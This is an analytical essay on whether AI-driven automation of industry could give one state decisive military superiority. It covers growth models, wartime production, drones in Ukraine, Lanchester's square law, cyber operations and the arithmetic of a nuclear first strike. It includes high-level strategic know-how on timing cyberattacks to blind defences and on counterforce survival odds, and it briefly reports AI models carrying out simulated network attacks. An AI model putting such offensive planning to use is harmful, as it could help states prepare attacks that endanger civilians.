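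Metals become harder to extract as miners use up the best deposits. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today, and Binder estimates that it would approach 0.15 percent if the economy grew tenfold. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock, and separating them takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. Oil is a more serious problem, because growing the economy fourfold would use up most of what remains. Coal is plentiful, but burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate. The economy would take about 18 months to double if it ran on solar panels and batteries, about 17 on nuclear power, and 11 on fossil fuels at today's costs.

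Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so on average they wait only about half the building time before they become useful. Binder's table assumes a wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. If the waits were two years for buildings and three months for equipment, the economy would still double in about 18 months.

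Consumption has the largest effect on growth, and governments can change it. The last row of Binder's table uses a standard model of how people weigh consuming now against consuming more later, and including this consumption roughly halves the growth rate. A government in an arms race might hold consumption down. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would produce about twice as much as it after two years.

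The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers what would happen if factories also changed their methods. Robots do not need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Cheap labour would make some old methods attractive again. A steel mill in 1947, for example, used more workers but less machinery per ton of steel. Equipment that lasts thirty years would be wasteful in an economy that doubles every year, so factories would use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Binder estimates that such changes could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. He is less sure of this figure, partly because it extrapolates from how companies respond to small changes in wages.

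### Several years to the first doubling

These doubling times apply to an economy that consists mostly of heavy industry. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17 percent of output and construction 20 percent, compared with 1 percent and 5 percent in the United States today. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the United States would take to shift to such an economy if machines could do all work from the first day and living standards did not fall.

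Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and power plants are slow to build. Machinery and metal production double within months, but energy takes 4.3 years to double at today's working hours, or 2.4 years if every plant runs around the clock. Construction delays raise the shorter estimate to about four years. If people also consume half of the output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes another 2.3. Converting houses and shops into factories would save only a few months, because most are in use and few are suitable.

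A yearly doubling time is therefore a poor guide to the first few years of an industrial explosion. A state that began two years before its rival would soon have many more robots and machine tools, but at first only slightly more electricity. It would gain the fourfold advantage that two yearly doublings imply later, if the rival had not caught up by then.

Binder's estimate could be wrong in either direction. Investors might hesitate, and the first automated building sites would probably be slow. But companies may already have automated much of their work and expanded heavy industry by the time AI can do every job.

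### How fast American industry grew in the Second World War

The United States once came close to this pace of reorganisation with human workers. The table gives rounded figures for its military aircraft and Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship.

| Year | Military aircraft | Liberty ships |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,200 | none |
| 1940 | 6,000 | none |
| 1941 | 19,400 | 2 |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 540 |
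| 1943 | 85,900 | 1,240 |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 700 |

Between 1939 and 1943, aircraft production rose 39-fold, doubling every nine months on average. The whole economy took five years to grow by about 90 percent. Aircraft factories could expand so much faster because they drew workers and metal from the rest of the economy. The government also stopped civilian car production in February 1942, which freed some of the country's best factories for war work.

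Machine tools were the first bottleneck in American war production. Toolmakers raised their output more than sixfold between 1939 and 1942, then cut back once the new factories had their equipment. Metals were next. In 1942 the economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan showed that the armed forces had ordered more than the country could make, and the government scaled back its plans and began rationing steel, copper and aluminium among manufacturers. By 1944 workers were scarce too, as unemployment had fallen from about 17 percent in 1939 to close to 1 percent.

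New factories also took time to reach full speed. Ford broke ground for a bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, in the spring of 1941. It completed its first bombers in the autumn of 1942 but did not reach its target of one an hour until 1944.

Shipyards improved faster. The first Liberty ship took 244 days to build, and by 1943 the average was about 40. The yards built large sections separately and then welded them together, and new workers could learn welding quickly. The economist Peter Thompson later found that much of the gain other economists had credited to experience came from extra equipment. Building at this speed also hurt quality. Many hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two.

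The wartime figures support Binder's claim that certain industries can double in less than a year. They are weaker evidence about a whole economy, because the United States began with millions of unemployed people and a very small aircraft industry. Robots would have removed the shortage of workers in 1944, but not the earlier shortages of tools and metal.

### Before and after full automation

Binder's calculation starts when machines can do all the work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, also considers what comes before and after that point, and describes three stages.

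In the first, AI directs human workers. AI will probably master office work before it can control robots well. Until then, it could watch a worker through a phone camera and explain what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would double the output of the average worker, that better management would triple the output of the average firm, and that office workers moving to manual jobs would double the workforce. Together, these would raise output about tenfold. That estimate seems too high. Good firms are productive partly because they hire good workers, so the first two gains overlap. Making ten times as many cars would also take ten times as much steel, however well AI directed the workers.

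In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first, though their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The most recent doubling took six years. One of their methods, a simpler version of Binder's, compares what manufacturers own with what they produce. American manufacturers own about $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings and add about $2.6 trillion of value a year, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as they own. Better management by AI might shorten this.

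Unlike Binder, they expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after production has doubled about three times. If robots followed that pattern and the first doubling took a year, the first three doublings would take three years and the next three would take a year and a half.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar think such machines might double in number in days or weeks. As proof that a complex system can copy itself quickly, they cite fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions, and rats, which take about six weeks. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas a self-sufficient industry would have to start with ore and sunlight.

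### Molecular manufacturing

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the most extreme version of this idea in a 1981 paper and made it famous with his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Chemists today mix trillions of molecules and rely on random collisions to produce the right reaction. Drexler proposed machines, which he called assemblers, that would hold a reactive molecule in a tiny arm and press it against an exact spot, so that it bonded only there. By repeating this step, an assembler could build almost any stable structure, including a copy of itself. The wider idea is now called molecular manufacturing, or atomically precise manufacturing.

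Small machines work faster for their size. An arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, can make a million times as many movements a second because each movement covers a millionth of the distance. A system of tiny machines could therefore process its own weight in material much sooner than a large factory. The same principle applies at ordinary sizes. An engineer who commented on Binder's third part estimated that a machine shop a fifth of normal size could copy itself in about five weeks.

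Drexler imagined an assembler that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. In ten hours, 36 doublings would produce more than 68 billion assemblers. They would weigh a ton in less than a day and, if they did not run out of material first, more than the Earth in less than two days. He warned that a state with such machines could build a decisive military force with unprecedented speed. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) described a less dramatic design, a factory of fixed molecular machinery that could make its own weight in products in about an hour.

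Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Smalley argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and that there is no room for enough mechanical arms to control them all. He also argued that the arms would stick to the atoms they carried. Drexler replied that he had never proposed controlling every atom separately, and that cells already build proteins with a molecular machine called the ribosome. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make steel or computer chips. The exchange ended in 2003 without agreement.

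The US National Research Council reviewed the proposal in 2006 and concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such systems might reach. It recommended experiments.

Researchers have since demonstrated some of the abilities that molecular manufacturing would need. Physicists at IBM had already spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, and in 2003 a Japanese group used mechanical force alone to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put another in its place. In 2013 chemists in Manchester built a molecule that joins three amino acids in a set order, but each bond took hours, while a ribosome makes many every second. Scientists can now also design new proteins on a computer, which is how Drexler originally hoped to build the first assemblers. But nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, or any artificial molecular machine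 that can gather raw materials and make a complete copy of itself.

Living cells prove that self-copying molecular machinery is possible, but not that it can make missiles or factories, and no known experiment shows when it might. AI could shorten the research, but governments planning for the first years of a takeoff have much better reason to base their plans on ordinary factories.

### What could hold growth back

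One objection to rapid growth in ordinary factories is that machines cannot do some tasks. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. They call the tasks that limit output weak links. In one simple version of such a model, if tasks accounting for 90 percent of costs became free and the other 10 percent did not change, output would rise tenfold and then stop growing.

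Binder replies that people could move to the tasks that machines cannot do. If robots did 19 tasks out of 20, everyone could work on the last one, and output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This argument is convincing for jobs that many people can learn, but less so for jobs that only a few specialists can do, such as polishing the mirrors in the machines that print the most advanced chips. But even if growth were limited to tenfold, output could still double three times, which could make one state several times as strong as another.

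Such specialised tools are also a weak point in Binder's method. His tables count output in dollars, so they treat a cheap lathe and an advanced lithography machine as similar products. They also treat the United States as able to make everything it now imports. Binder later gave each industry its own construction delay, with extra time for chip plants to start up, and the result barely changed. Those delays account for slow construction, but not for a country lacking the knowledge to build a machine.

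Energy is a harder limit in the early years. American electricity production doubled about every ten years in the 1950s and 1960s and has grown slowly since about 2005. In Binder's model, it doubles in four years. Faster construction is possible, since China installed more solar capacity in 2024 than the United States had built in its history.

Permits could delay construction by years. The developers of SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to use federal land in 2008 and started building in 2023. In his third part, Binder assumes such delays disappear completely. He argues that a state or country that blocked automated factories would lose them to a more permissive one. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, similarly argues that holding back growth would require lasting global cooperation. It also objects that many people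 who cite physical limits never say how low those limits are.

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1 percent to American output over ten years. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate about 5 percent of tasks in that time, while Binder assumes they automate all of them, so the two are answering different questions. Some sceptics do expect very capable AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts an intelligence explosion but far less economic growth than the explosive models.

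Binder's work shows what today's machines could produce if AI ran them all, but not whether or when AI will be able to run them. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, likewise objected that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

### Who would start with more robots

China installs more factory robots than the rest of the world combined. The table uses figures for 2025 from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

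| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| China | 354,000 |
| United States | 38,500 |
| Japan | 36,200 |
| South Korea | 30,000 |
| Germany | just under 25,000 |
| India | 10,500 |

These figures count the robots installed in each country, including imports. Japan makes far more robots than it installs, because companies such as Fanuc and Yaskawa export most of their robots. Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China, about five times as many as American factories installed from all sources. Chinese production rose 32 percent in the first ten months of 2026, according to *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%* ("China's industrial robot output up 26% in October") (王, 2026). At that pace it would double in about two and a half years. The number of robots at work worldwide grew only 9 percent in 2025, to 5 million.

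China's lead in humanoid robots is even larger, though nobody knows exactly how many exist. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than 97 percent of them by Chinese companies, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), and IDC counted about 25,000. A Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). IDC's list of the ten largest makers includes one American company, Figure AI, which shipped a few dozen.

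Few of these robots do manufacturing work. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of the year, but most of the recent growth came from shops, theme parks and public transport, while factories and warehouses were mainly running trials (Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). IDC forecasts shipments of 750,000 humanoids in 2030. In Binder's model, more than 20 million are at work about four years after full automation begins.

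Robots are only a small part of what a self-expanding economy needs. In Binder's fastest-growing mix they account for 1.4 percent of output and data centres for 0.5 percent, far less than construction, machinery and metals. China would start closer to that mix. It makes about 12 times as much steel as the United States. If US output doubled every year, it would take about three and a half years to reach China's current level. The United States has far more computing power and better AI, so it might automate its factories first. But a seven-month lead in AI would not make up for China's lead in heavy industry, unless the United States could also stop China from getting similar AI soon afterwards.

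## Would greater output become usable military strength?

The output of factories and laboratories adds to a state's military strength only when its armed forces can use it. Engineers must design, test and manufacture a weapon. People or machines must then learn to operate it, officers must work out how to fight with it, and supplies must reach it. Automation would shorten some of these steps far more than others.

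### From factory to armed force

AI helps most with designs that a computer can check cheaply. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper by three Los Alamos researchers, gives code-breaking as an example. A team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars on one promising idea, while AI agents could produce and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all would fail, but one success would be enough. The paper puts new ways of finding submarines in the same class, which seems doubtful because only trials at sea can show whether a detector works.

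Building and testing take much longer than design. Generous and colleagues note that the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead usually take a decade. Robots could do much of this work faster and build more prototypes, so that engineers could run many tests at once. But some tests would still have to follow others, because engineers can't test a fix until an earlier test has revealed the fault. The F-35 fighter first flew in 2006, and the Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until 2024, partly because a simulator for the final combat tests was years late.

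Training could shrink from years to minutes. An air force needs at least two years to train a fighter pilot, but once a program can fly one aircraft well, the air force can copy it to every other aircraft of the same type. RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* claims that millions of working robots would be a ready reserve that could switch to military roles in an afternoon. New software could spread that fast, but battlefields lack the flat floors, charging points and reliable radio links that robots have in a warehouse. Such robots would be more useful behind the front, and Vision of Humanity reports that most military robots are expected to scout, clear mines and carry supplies.

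Officers also have to find the best way to use a new weapon. CSET (2021), a research centre at Georgetown University, cites the German Blitzkrieg, which used motor vehicles and radios in a new way. In May 1940 France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany. The Germans massed their tanks and directed them by radio, while many French tanks had no radio, and France was defeated within six weeks. AI could try out thousands of tactics in simulation, but the results would depend on assumptions about how the enemy fights.

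Supplies take time to move however fast factories make them. In 1990 the United States needed more than five months to move half a million troops and their equipment to the Persian Gulf, even though no enemy attacked the ships. Weapons stocks also matter. Christian Brose, president of Anduril, a company that sells lower-cost weapons, told the Hoover Institution that the United States had prepared for short wars with expensive weapons it could not quickly replace.

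Command may be the step where a large automated force needs AI most. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) argues that no person or ordinary computer system could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day. Political leaders would still have to choose the aims of the war and decide how much authority to give the machines. A state that invented a weapon two years before its rival would lose the benefit if it then took two years longer to get through all these steps.

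### Lanchester's square law

Suppose the leader does get its extra weapons to the battlefield. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer and carmaker, worked out in 1914 how much an advantage in numbers might be worth. He imagined two forces, Blue and Red, in which every unit can see and shoot at every enemy unit. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it and how good they are:

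dB/dt = −r × R

dR/dt = −b × B

B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red units still fighting. Each Blue unit destroys b Red units a day, and each Red unit destroys r Blue units. Dividing the first equation by the second and adding up the losses over the battle shows that one quantity never changes:

b × B² − r × R² = constant

A force's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. If 4,000 Blue units fight 1,000 Red units of equal quality until Red has none left, Blue loses 127 units and keeps √(4,000² − 1,000²) = 3,873, or 97 percent. Blue loses so few because it has four times as many units shooting, and each receives a quarter as much fire as it would in an equal fight. Red's units would need to be 16 times as good as Blue's to match Blue's strength.

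| Larger force's advantage in numbers | Share of larger force that survives | Quality the smaller force needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 75% | 2.25 times |
| 2 times | 87% | 4 times |
| 4 times | 97% | 16 times |
| 16 times | 99.8% | 256 times |

The last row corresponds to a four-year lead in an economy that doubles every year. If the law held, a rival that far behind could not plausibly improve quality enough to make up for its smaller numbers.

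The law fails when units cannot all see and shoot at each other. In a mountain pass, only the units at the front can fight. Dispersed forces may meet in small groups, so the larger side never uses all its units at once. If gunners fire into a forest without seeing the enemy, they hit fewer targets when fewer are hiding there. When both sides fire blindly, strength depends on quality multiplied by numbers, not numbers squared, so a force outnumbered four to one needs only four times the quality to match its enemy.

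Researchers have found mixed support for the law in real battles. J. H. Engel showed in 1954 that the equations could reproduce American losses on Iwo Jima, a small island that the Japanese garrison could neither leave nor reinforce. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) used daily records from two much larger battles, Kursk and the Ardennes, and found that none of Lanchester's basic laws fitted well.

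Governments also rarely fight until one side has nothing left. Vietnam's government later said that about 1.1 million fighters on its side died in the Vietnam War, compared with 58,000 Americans, but the United States withdrew. The law applies even less to nuclear weapons, since a handful of surviving missiles could destroy the larger side's cities.

### Technology or skill in the Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War is the usual example of quality defeating numbers. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that it shows what a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in to defend Kuwait. After five weeks of bombing, an American-led coalition defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting. Aschenbrenner gives these losses:

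| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 292 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| Tanks lost | 31 | more than 3,000 |

About half of the American deaths were from accidents and other causes outside combat, and some later estimates of the Iraqi dead are far lower. The difference in tank losses is harder to dispute. If two forces of 3,000 tanks each had fought, and one had destroyed the other while losing 31, Lanchester's equations would imply that each of the winner's tanks was nearly 50 times as effective as each of the loser's. But aircraft destroyed many of the Iraqi tanks, and crews abandoned others.

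Better equipment explains part of the result. American crews had thermal sights, which detect heat, so they could hit Iraqi tanks through smoke and blowing sand before the Iraqis saw them. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that this advantage would have mattered much less against a competent army. Iraqi troops had piled loose sand around their tanks, which revealed the tanks' positions and did not stop shells. They also posted too few lookouts to warn of an attack. US Marines in older-model tanks also suffered few losses. At the US Army's desert training centre, American units with modern equipment often lost mock battles to a resident force that used imitation Soviet equipment but knew the ground and practised constantly.

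Biddle concluded that technology had made Iraqi mistakes much more damaging to Iraq. Thomas Keaney, who had helped write an official study of the air campaign, replied in 1997 that Biddle had given too little weight to the bombing, which had broken many Iraqi units before the ground attack began. This war alone cannot settle the disagreement, because the coalition had better technology, better training and control of the air at the same time.

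Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be as decisive as the coalition's advantage was. If Biddle is right, that comparison overstates the leader's advantage, since China or the United States would probably make fewer basic errors than Iraq did. But advanced AI might also supply the skill. A force whose software planned well and operated every weapon expertly could have the coalition's advantages in both technology and skill, while its rival still relied on people.

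### Drones in the Russia-Ukraine war

Few weapons have gone into mass production as fast as the small drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching through the drone's camera. The table gives approximate output of all types, mostly from the governments' own statements.

| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
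| 2022 | a few thousand | not known |
| 2023 | several hundred thousand | 140,000 |
| 2024 | about 2 million | about 1.5 million |
| 2025 | about 4 million | about 2 million FPV drones planned, by Ukrainian estimates |
| 2026 | 10 million planned | no reliable figure |

Both governments had reason to exaggerate, and they may not have counted the same kinds of drone. Ferguson cites President Zelensky for the Ukrainian target for 2026, and puts current output at 10,000 to 20,000 a day, or 4 to 7 million a year. Despite these uncertainties, Ukrainian production doubled about every four months between 2022 and 2025, faster than the industrial explosions that Binder's model predicts. It could grow so quickly because the drones are simple and workshops could assemble them from civilian parts, many of them Chinese.

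More drones did not produce a matching increase in damage. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of Britain's Royal United Services Institute estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming caused many of the failures, and bad weather, faulty parts and pilots' mistakes caused others. Watling and Reynolds still attributed most of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment to drones.

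Each side found ways round the other's weapons within weeks or months. The defence analyst Daniel Patt told the US Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American satellite-guided shell, was 70 percent effective when Ukrainian gunners first fired it, but only 6 percent effective six weeks later because of Russian jamming. Drone pilots at first escaped jamming by changing radio frequencies. In 2024 Russian units began using drones controlled through a trailing glass fibre, which jammers cannot block. Ukraine fielded large numbers of its own the following year, and both armies hung nets over roads to catch them. Ukraine also built cheap interceptor drones to ram Russia's long-range attack drones. Ferguson reports that new products now appear every few weeks because Ukrainian manufacturers work directly with units at the front.

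Neither side kept an advantage for long in the first four years of the war. Ukraine led in small drones in 2023, but Russia then caught up in numbers and moved ahead with fibre-guided drones. Russia's other advantages were not decisive. Shashank Joshi, a defence journalist at *The Economist*, argued in ChinaTalk's *Trump's Pivot to Putin* that more soldiers and firepower do not always bring decisive wins, and that Russia's lead in artillery had disappeared.

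Ferguson believes Ukraine had moved clearly ahead by June 2026. He writes that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties and that Russia loses 35,000 soldiers a month but recruits only 29,000. Much of his evidence comes from Ukrainian commanders, and his claim that Russian casualties now vastly outnumber Ukrainian ones comes from an unnamed investor in Ukraine's arms industry. If the figures are roughly right, Ukraine's advantage comes more from better organisation than from higher output, since Russia has the larger economy.

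The war in Ukraine shows how fast a competent enemy can respond to new weapons, but it is a poor test of the effects of a large capability gap. Russian and Ukrainian output differed by perhaps a factor of two or three, both sides bought parts from the same Chinese suppliers, and each could pick up and study the other's crashed drones. A state with 16 times its rival's output could lose most of its drones to countermeasures and still have more left than the rival had built.

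### Slow adoption and difficult copying

Armed forces often take decades to make full use of an invention. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz attributed the delay to the money required and to how much an organisation must change its training, careers and way of fighting. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and only a few countries have ever run large carrier fleets. Nuclear weapons are also expensive, but at first they required less organisational change because air forces could drop them from bombers much as they dropped other bombs.

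In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz examined narrow AI, meaning systems for limited tasks. He expected military AI to spread quickly if it stayed close to commercial products, because many countries could then buy or adapt it, and more slowly if it was specialised for military use. He also expected armed forces to struggle with the changes needed to use AI, even where the software was cheap.

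In *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity. They argue that technologies with many uses affect military power broadly, but only after a long delay, and that such technologies favour states with a strong industrial base in them. The dynamo dates from 1866 and the transformer from 1886. Ding and Dafoe note that observers looking back after the Second World War ranked electricity among the three great influences on twentieth-century naval warfare, because by then it had changed communications, machinery and much else on ships. AI may spread faster than electricity did, because copying software takes less time than installing electrical systems on ships.

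A technological leader's existing forces can slow its adoption of new weapons. Ferguson describes the US military as tied to costly crewed ships and aircraft. In December 2025 the Pentagon set a goal of 300,000 military drones by 2027, about a twentieth of what he estimates Ukraine makes. He blames this lack of drones for what he considers an American defeat in the war with Iran that began in early 2026. America's lead in AI models did not give it a large drone force.

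Other research suggests that rivals would also be slow to copy the leader's weapons. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), argue that modern weapons have become too complex to reproduce from blueprints alone. In the early 1960s an F-4 fighter had about a thousand lines of software, while the F-35 has more than five million. Engineers learn much of what they need to make such an aircraft work by building earlier ones. Before the First World War, Germany could copy Britain's new battleships within a few years, but China, despite extensive spying, struggled for decades to make jet engines as good as American ones. China's progress since 2019 has weakened this example, because it has now built hundreds of stealth fighters and powers most of them with its own engines.

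The two findings have opposite implications for a state that leads a rapid takeoff. Slow adoption would delay the benefit of its inventions and give rivals time to respond, but the difficulty of copying would help it keep any advantage it gained. The leader would gain most if automated forces made adoption quick while copying stayed slow.

AI could also make copying easier. If an AI model ran an engine factory and contained the practical knowledge of how to make the engines, a rival state that stole the model would get most of that knowledge at once. It would still need the machine tools and materials, but not a generation of experienced engineers.

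### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks need computers but no weapons factories. *Situational Awareness* suggests that superhuman hacking alone might shut down a less advanced military before the leading state had deployed much else.

Cyberattacks have had much less effect in war so far. Russian attacks cut off electricity for hundreds of thousands of Ukrainians in 2015 and 2016, and the NotPetya malware did more than $10 billion of damage worldwide in 2017. Many experts therefore expected a decisive cyber campaign when Russia invaded in 2022. Hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems as the invasion began, including some used by Ukrainian forces, but within days Ukraine was receiving terminals for another satellite service, Starlink. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) attributes the modest role of cyberattacks to the months of planning and thousands of hours of skilled work that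 a sophisticated attack requires. Commanders therefore could not order a new one in response to a sudden change at the front.

AI could remove that limit. On AISI's simulated networks, the best American models of 2026 carried out most of a long attack unaided. An attacker could run many copies of such a model against different targets at once. Withers adds that this may favour the attacker, who can spend heavily on one weak point while the defender must pay to check everything.

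A range is easier to attack than a defended network. Its designers ensure that at least one route to the target exists. No defender is watching, so the model can make clumsy moves that would set off an alarm and get it locked out of a defended network. Real networks also change from week to week, and some important military systems have no direct connection to the internet. On the other hand, a real network may have old, unpatched software and thousands of employees who can be tricked into giving away a password. Withers judged in September 2025 that AI did better in controlled tests than in real operations. Models have improved a great deal since then, and tests on ranges without defenders cannot measure how much of that difference remains.

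Even a successful cyberattack may give only a brief military advantage. Defenders can disconnect computers, restore backups and repair the flaw, and the same attack may then fail. The leading state would gain most by timing an attack to blind radars or cut communications just before its other forces moved. It could also use its better AI to repair flaws in its own networks before rivals could exploit them, which would give it an advantage in defense as well as attack.

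### Could doubling a rival's output buy decades of technological advantage?

According to the summary of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, a country with twice its rival's output could have a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure probably comes from treating one doubling of output as a 30-year lead, because national economies usually take 30 years to double.

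The rule gives absurd results when applied to countries today. Forethought's example is an American economy eight times the size of Britain's. That is three doublings, which would put Britain 90 years behind, but both countries' air forces fly the F-35. The United States has more people, and the two countries trade and share technology, so the difference in their output is a poor measure of how advanced their weapons are. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* makes a related objection to comparing states by output, which measures the size of an economy and not its efficiency.

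The size of the leader's technological advantage depends on how it doubled its output. If it built twice as many of the same factories, it would have twice as many weapons of the same design and no technological advantage. Binder's basic model of an automated economy describes this kind of growth. If better technology alone doubled output, the advantage could be more than 30 years, because new technology has accounted for only part of past growth, and more workers and equipment for the rest.

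Output and technology may rise together, because many experiments need machines, materials and energy. Forethought expects some kinds of research to speed up only after an industrial explosion has begun to supply these inputs. OpenAI also says that economic strength has mattered more than any one weapon over long periods, citing the steamships that extended the reach of European armies. But these effects took decades to appear, and a speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* points out that nobody yet knows whether each advance in AI brings an equal gain in national security.

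The claim is therefore plausible for a leader that doubles its output mainly through new technology, keeps that technology from its rival and equips its forces before the rival catches up. Without those conditions, doubling output might only double the number of weapons. By Lanchester's law, a force with a two-to-one advantage would lose 13 percent of its units while destroying an enemy whose units were equally good. The enemy could also avoid the open battle that the law assumes.

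## Would nuclear weapons still protect the state that falls behind?

A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The economist Thomas Schelling thought this mattered more than the size of the explosions. Before 1945, a state had to win battles to protect itself, and winning depended largely on population and industry. Now even a poor state with a few usable nuclear weapons can do an invader more harm than the conquest is worth.

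James Fearon develops this argument in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). His main example is North Korea, which has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy. It has perhaps 60 nuclear warheads and the United States has about 3,700, but American leaders cannot safely invade it and have not been able to make it stop building more warheads. The example is imperfect because North Korea can also shell Seoul with ordinary artillery, and nobody invaded it between 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006.

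Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival much better than its other interests. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. A weak state will accept a very high risk to save its government, but a much lower one for a distant ally or a disputed island. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

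### The arsenals in 2026

The table gives independent estimates for 2026. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bomber bases, ready for use.

| Country | Military stockpile | Deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | about 1,800 |
| United States | 3,700 | about 1,800 |
| China | 620 | about 34 |

France and Britain together have about 500 nuclear warheads. According to SIPRI figures in NDTV's *India Adds More Nuclear Warheads*, India has 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60.

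China's stockpile has roughly tripled since 2020, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put it at approximately 600 warheads in July. The Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. China would need to add nearly 100 a year to get there, but SIPRI estimates that it added only about 20 in 2025. China has also built three fields of missile silos with room for up to 320 launchers, though analysts disagree about how many are in use. The Pentagon claimed that China had loaded more than 100. In *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (January 2026), Korda could not confirm this from satellite images, while SIPRI wrote in June that China had loaded hundreds.

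No treaty now limits any of these arsenals. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen that November, but El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* reported before the meeting that American officials expected no deal.

### What a 95 percent strike would leave

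Suppose a state attacks 200 nuclear targets, such as silos, mobile launchers and submarines, and has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. On average, 10 survive (200 × 0.05). If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500.

| Chance of destroying each target | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 1 in 28,500 |
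| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.97% | 0.06 | 94% |

Some targets also matter more than others. Each of China's six missile submarines carries 12 missiles. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies nuclear strategy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Rodriguez in November 2025 that one submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. An attacker that destroyed 199 targets but missed one submarine might still lose dozens of cities.

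If the attacker's missile defences could also shoot down 80 percent of the surviving missiles, each target would have only a 1 percent chance of surviving and then getting a missile through, which is equivalent to the second row of the table. To match the third row, the defences would have to shoot down 98 percent.

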